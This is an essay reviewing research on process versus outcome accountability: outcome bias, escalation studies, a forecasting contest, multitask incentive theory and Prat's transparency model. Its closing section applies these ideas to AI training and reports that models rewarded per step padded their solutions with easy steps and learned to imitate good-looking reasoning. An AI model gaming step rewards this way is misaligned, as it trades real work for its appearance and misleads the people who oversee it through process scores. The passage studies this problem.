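People tend to judge a sensible decision more harshly when it turns out badly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

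The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but those seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

The original experiment had only twenty students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people and found a larger effect. Each person saw only one version of the case, whereas the original students saw both, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it.

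Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is fair evidence against a decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to lie about it. Evaluators show outcome bias when they still count the result after learning everything relevant.

Evaluators who look at the work instead of the result can make a different mistake by giving credit for the time or effort that went into it. *The input bias* (2003) warns that measures of time and effort are often easy to manipulate or misrepresent.

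### Experiments that favoured process accountability

In an experiment by Simonson and Staw (1992), participants invested in a product, learned that it was doing badly, and then decided how much more to spend on it. Those who expected to justify their decision process spent less on the failing product than those who expected to justify the outcome. The natural explanation seemed to be that a person who must answer for a loss has a reason to keep trying to reverse it.

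Sluga notes that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues later tried to replicate this result twice, first with a close copy of the original procedure and then with a stronger manipulation and more people, and found no effect either time. Escalation of commitment, the tendency that process accountability was supposed to reduce, is itself in some doubt. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) found no sign of it among 365 people, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for the 1976 study that first reported it.

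In a study of probability judgements by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), participants who had to justify their process were better calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. The researchers argued that outcome accountability gives people a reason to do well but no guidance on how, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. But according to Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, participants who had to justify their process also made more use of irrelevant information.

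De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. Their participants learned to predict a number from several cues. Process accountability improved accuracy when each cue added a fixed amount to the answer, so that a person could work out a rule and apply it. In other tasks, the relation between cues and answer was curved, and people may do better by remembering similar cases than by looking for a rule. Hoffmann and colleagues report that process and outcome accountability produced equal accuracy on such a task.

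Hoffmann and colleagues then tested whether having to explain oneself pushes people towards rules. Participants estimated how poisonous pictured bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from features such as the length of their legs and the number of spots on their backs. During training, one group had to explain 20 of its 250 judgements well enough for someone else to reproduce them. These are the average errors on new bugs:

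| How the features combined | Had to explain | Did not have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied together | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Added together | 6.2 | 5.8 |

Explaining their judgements did not reliably make people more or less accurate, and it did not change their strategies. It only made them less confident in the judgements they had just explained. But everyone in these experiments earned money for accuracy, so the researchers tested adding explanations to an outcome incentive, not replacing the incentive with explanations.

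More recent work on realistic decisions still tends to favour process accountability. *How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) reports an eye-tracking study in which people made better funding decisions when they were held accountable for their process. But Sluga found almost no independent replications in this literature, so the evidence that process accountability works better overall comes largely from single studies.

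### Explaining oneself and following rules

Process accountability in a laboratory is often quite unlike process accountability at work. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, note that most experimenters told participants to expect questions about their reasoning but not what good reasoning would look like. People who don't know what an evaluator wants tend to consider more sides of a question, so that they can defend themselves against any criticism. Employees usually do know, because the organisation has written it down as rules, and they can satisfy the evaluator by following a rule even when it is a bad one.

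Patil and colleagues also suspect that in many experiments the two groups felt they were treated differently. People interviewed about their reasoning have a reason to think their views matter, which a bonus for a correct answer doesn't give them. Some of the benefit of process accountability may therefore have come from feeling respected.

Sluga sees the difference between the laboratory and the workplace as an opportunity. If open-ended questions make people think better than written rules do, organisations could ask more such questions.

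### A ten-month forecasting contest

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer test with guidelines closer to a profession's. They randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. Over ten months, the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date, and revise their answers as events unfolded.

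Everyone received the same training, which taught habits such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The groups differed only in what they answered for:

- **Outcome:** the accuracy of their forecasts.
- **Process:** a score out of 100. Half came from four activities that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated how useful the written reasoning was and how well it applied the training.
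- **Hybrid:** accuracy and process, weighted equally.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives 75% to the answer that turns out right and 25% to the other, the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Lower is better. The table gives the score of each group's average forecast, and how often the group's written reasoning led another forecaster to change a prediction:

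| Accountability | Brier score | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

On a question with two possible answers, these scores correspond to giving the right answer a probability of about 59%, 61% and 63%. The gap was modest, and even smaller between individual forecasters. But it grew during the contest, which suggests that people held accountable for accuracy learned more from their results.

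In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate. Yet the people with the strongest incentive to use them made the least accurate forecasts. Perhaps some applied the guidelines where they would earn credit rather than where they would improve the forecast, but the experiment did not test this.

Process accountability made knowledge easier to share because the process group's reasoning persuaded more readers. When readers changed a forecast, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the reasoning. Hybrid accountability kept most of the advantage in persuasion and came close to outcome accountability in accuracy.

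Chang and colleagues acknowledge that different guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group. The contest also suited outcome accountability unusually well, because every question had a clear answer and answers became available throughout the contest.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

Economists have explained some of these patterns without assuming any bias. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) considered a worker who divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one the employer cannot.

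Suppose a teacher should teach both basic skills and reasoning, but the school can test only basic skills. The value to pupils is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On a fixed salary, the teacher willingly works ten hours and splits them evenly, which is worth 5 × 5 = 25. With a bonus for test scores, the teacher works twelve hours but spends them all on basic skills, which is worth 12 × 0 = 0. The fixed salary is better even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

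Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and giving another person the rest. That won't work if the tasks belong together, as they do for the teacher.

The same problem affects process measures, because an employer can count some activities more easily than others. Forecasters who know that links earn points can add links. Chang and colleagues made this harder by explaining their method in general terms without revealing which activities earned points.

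### Why watching someone's choices can backfire

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) showed that when employees care about looking capable, an employer can be worse off seeing both what they do and how it turns out than seeing only the results.

Suppose that each quarter one of two shares will rise, either a newcomer's or an established company's, with equal chances. Half of all fund managers are able and half are weak, but none of them knows which kind they are. Able managers more often see promise in the newcomer, sometimes wrongly:

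| Analysis favours the newcomer | When the newcomer will rise | When the established company will rise |
|---|---|---|
| Able manager | 90% | 50% |
| Weak manager | 30% | 10% |

The model then works as follows:

1. Managers who follow their own analysis pick the right share 70% of the time if they are able and 60% if they are weak, or 65% on average.
2. If investors see only the returns, a right pick raises their estimate that the manager is able from 50% to 54%, and a wrong one lowers it to 43%. Managers therefore want to be right, and they follow their analysis.
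3. If investors also see which share the manager bought, they draw conclusions from the choice itself. A manager who buys the newcomer and loses has an 83% chance of being able (50 / (50 + 10)). One who buys the established company and wins has only a 36% chance (50 / (50 + 90)).
4. Every manager now does better by buying the newcomer, whatever the analysis indicates. They are right only 50% of the time, and because they all make the same choice, investors can no longer tell who is able.

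The managers make the choice people expect of an able manager, which here is the bolder one. Investors get worse decisions and learn less about which managers to trust. Prat's result depends on one choice making a manager look much more capable than the other. If able and weak managers favoured the newcomer equally often, and able managers were right more often, letting investors see the choice would do no harm.

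### Conditions that favour each system

*Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes two errors that people make when conditions change: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. The characteristic failure under process accountability is box-ticking, where employees follow the accepted procedure and excuse a poor result by saying they did everything it required.

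Outcome accountability leaves people free to abandon a bad procedure, but it rewards luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) found that oil executives earned more when the oil price rose, though they had no control over it. Outcome accountability also rewards manipulation, as when a teacher whose bonus depends on test scores changes pupils' wrong answers. Process accountability doesn't remove the influence of luck either. In an experiment by Markman and Tetlock, people who had to justify how they made their decisions put less money into investments that had nearly failed and more into those that had nearly succeeded.

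Process accountability therefore makes most sense when results depend heavily on things the person can't control and there is good evidence about which practices work. Medicine is often like this, and a clinician who learns that a patient received the wrong drug also knows what to change. Chang and colleagues add that process accountability also suits work where people must coordinate. Outcome accountability suits work with frequent, hard-to-fake results better, particularly if conditions change faster than anyone can rewrite the rules. Neither works for every task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017) found that holding people accountable generally did not improve their judgement on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

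Managers' preferences between the systems also vary with their politics. In *Accountability and Ideology*, liberal managers preferred process accountability when they knew nothing about the type of work. The split between liberals and conservatives widened for public schools and reversed for affirmative action. The two sides agreed once they had clear evidence about how trustworthy the employees were and how reliably effort led to success.

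### How far the comparison with AI goes

Ought presents its work on AI as part of a wider effort to build institutions that decide well without outcome data. The economic argument about measurement applies best to AI, because it depends only on what earns a reward, and models trained on sums of step scores padded their solutions with easy steps. Outcome bias could also affect human labellers, since those who marked steps for PRM800K knew the final answer. The psychological experiments are a weaker guide because they concern people who feel stress, want respect and can decide how seriously to take a guideline, while training changes the model itself. Luck also matters less in training, because a developer can average over millions of attempts, whereas a physician may be judged on a single operation. Prat's managers conform to protect their reputations. A model in training need not have that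 motive, but it can still learn to write steps that score well because they resemble a good solver's.
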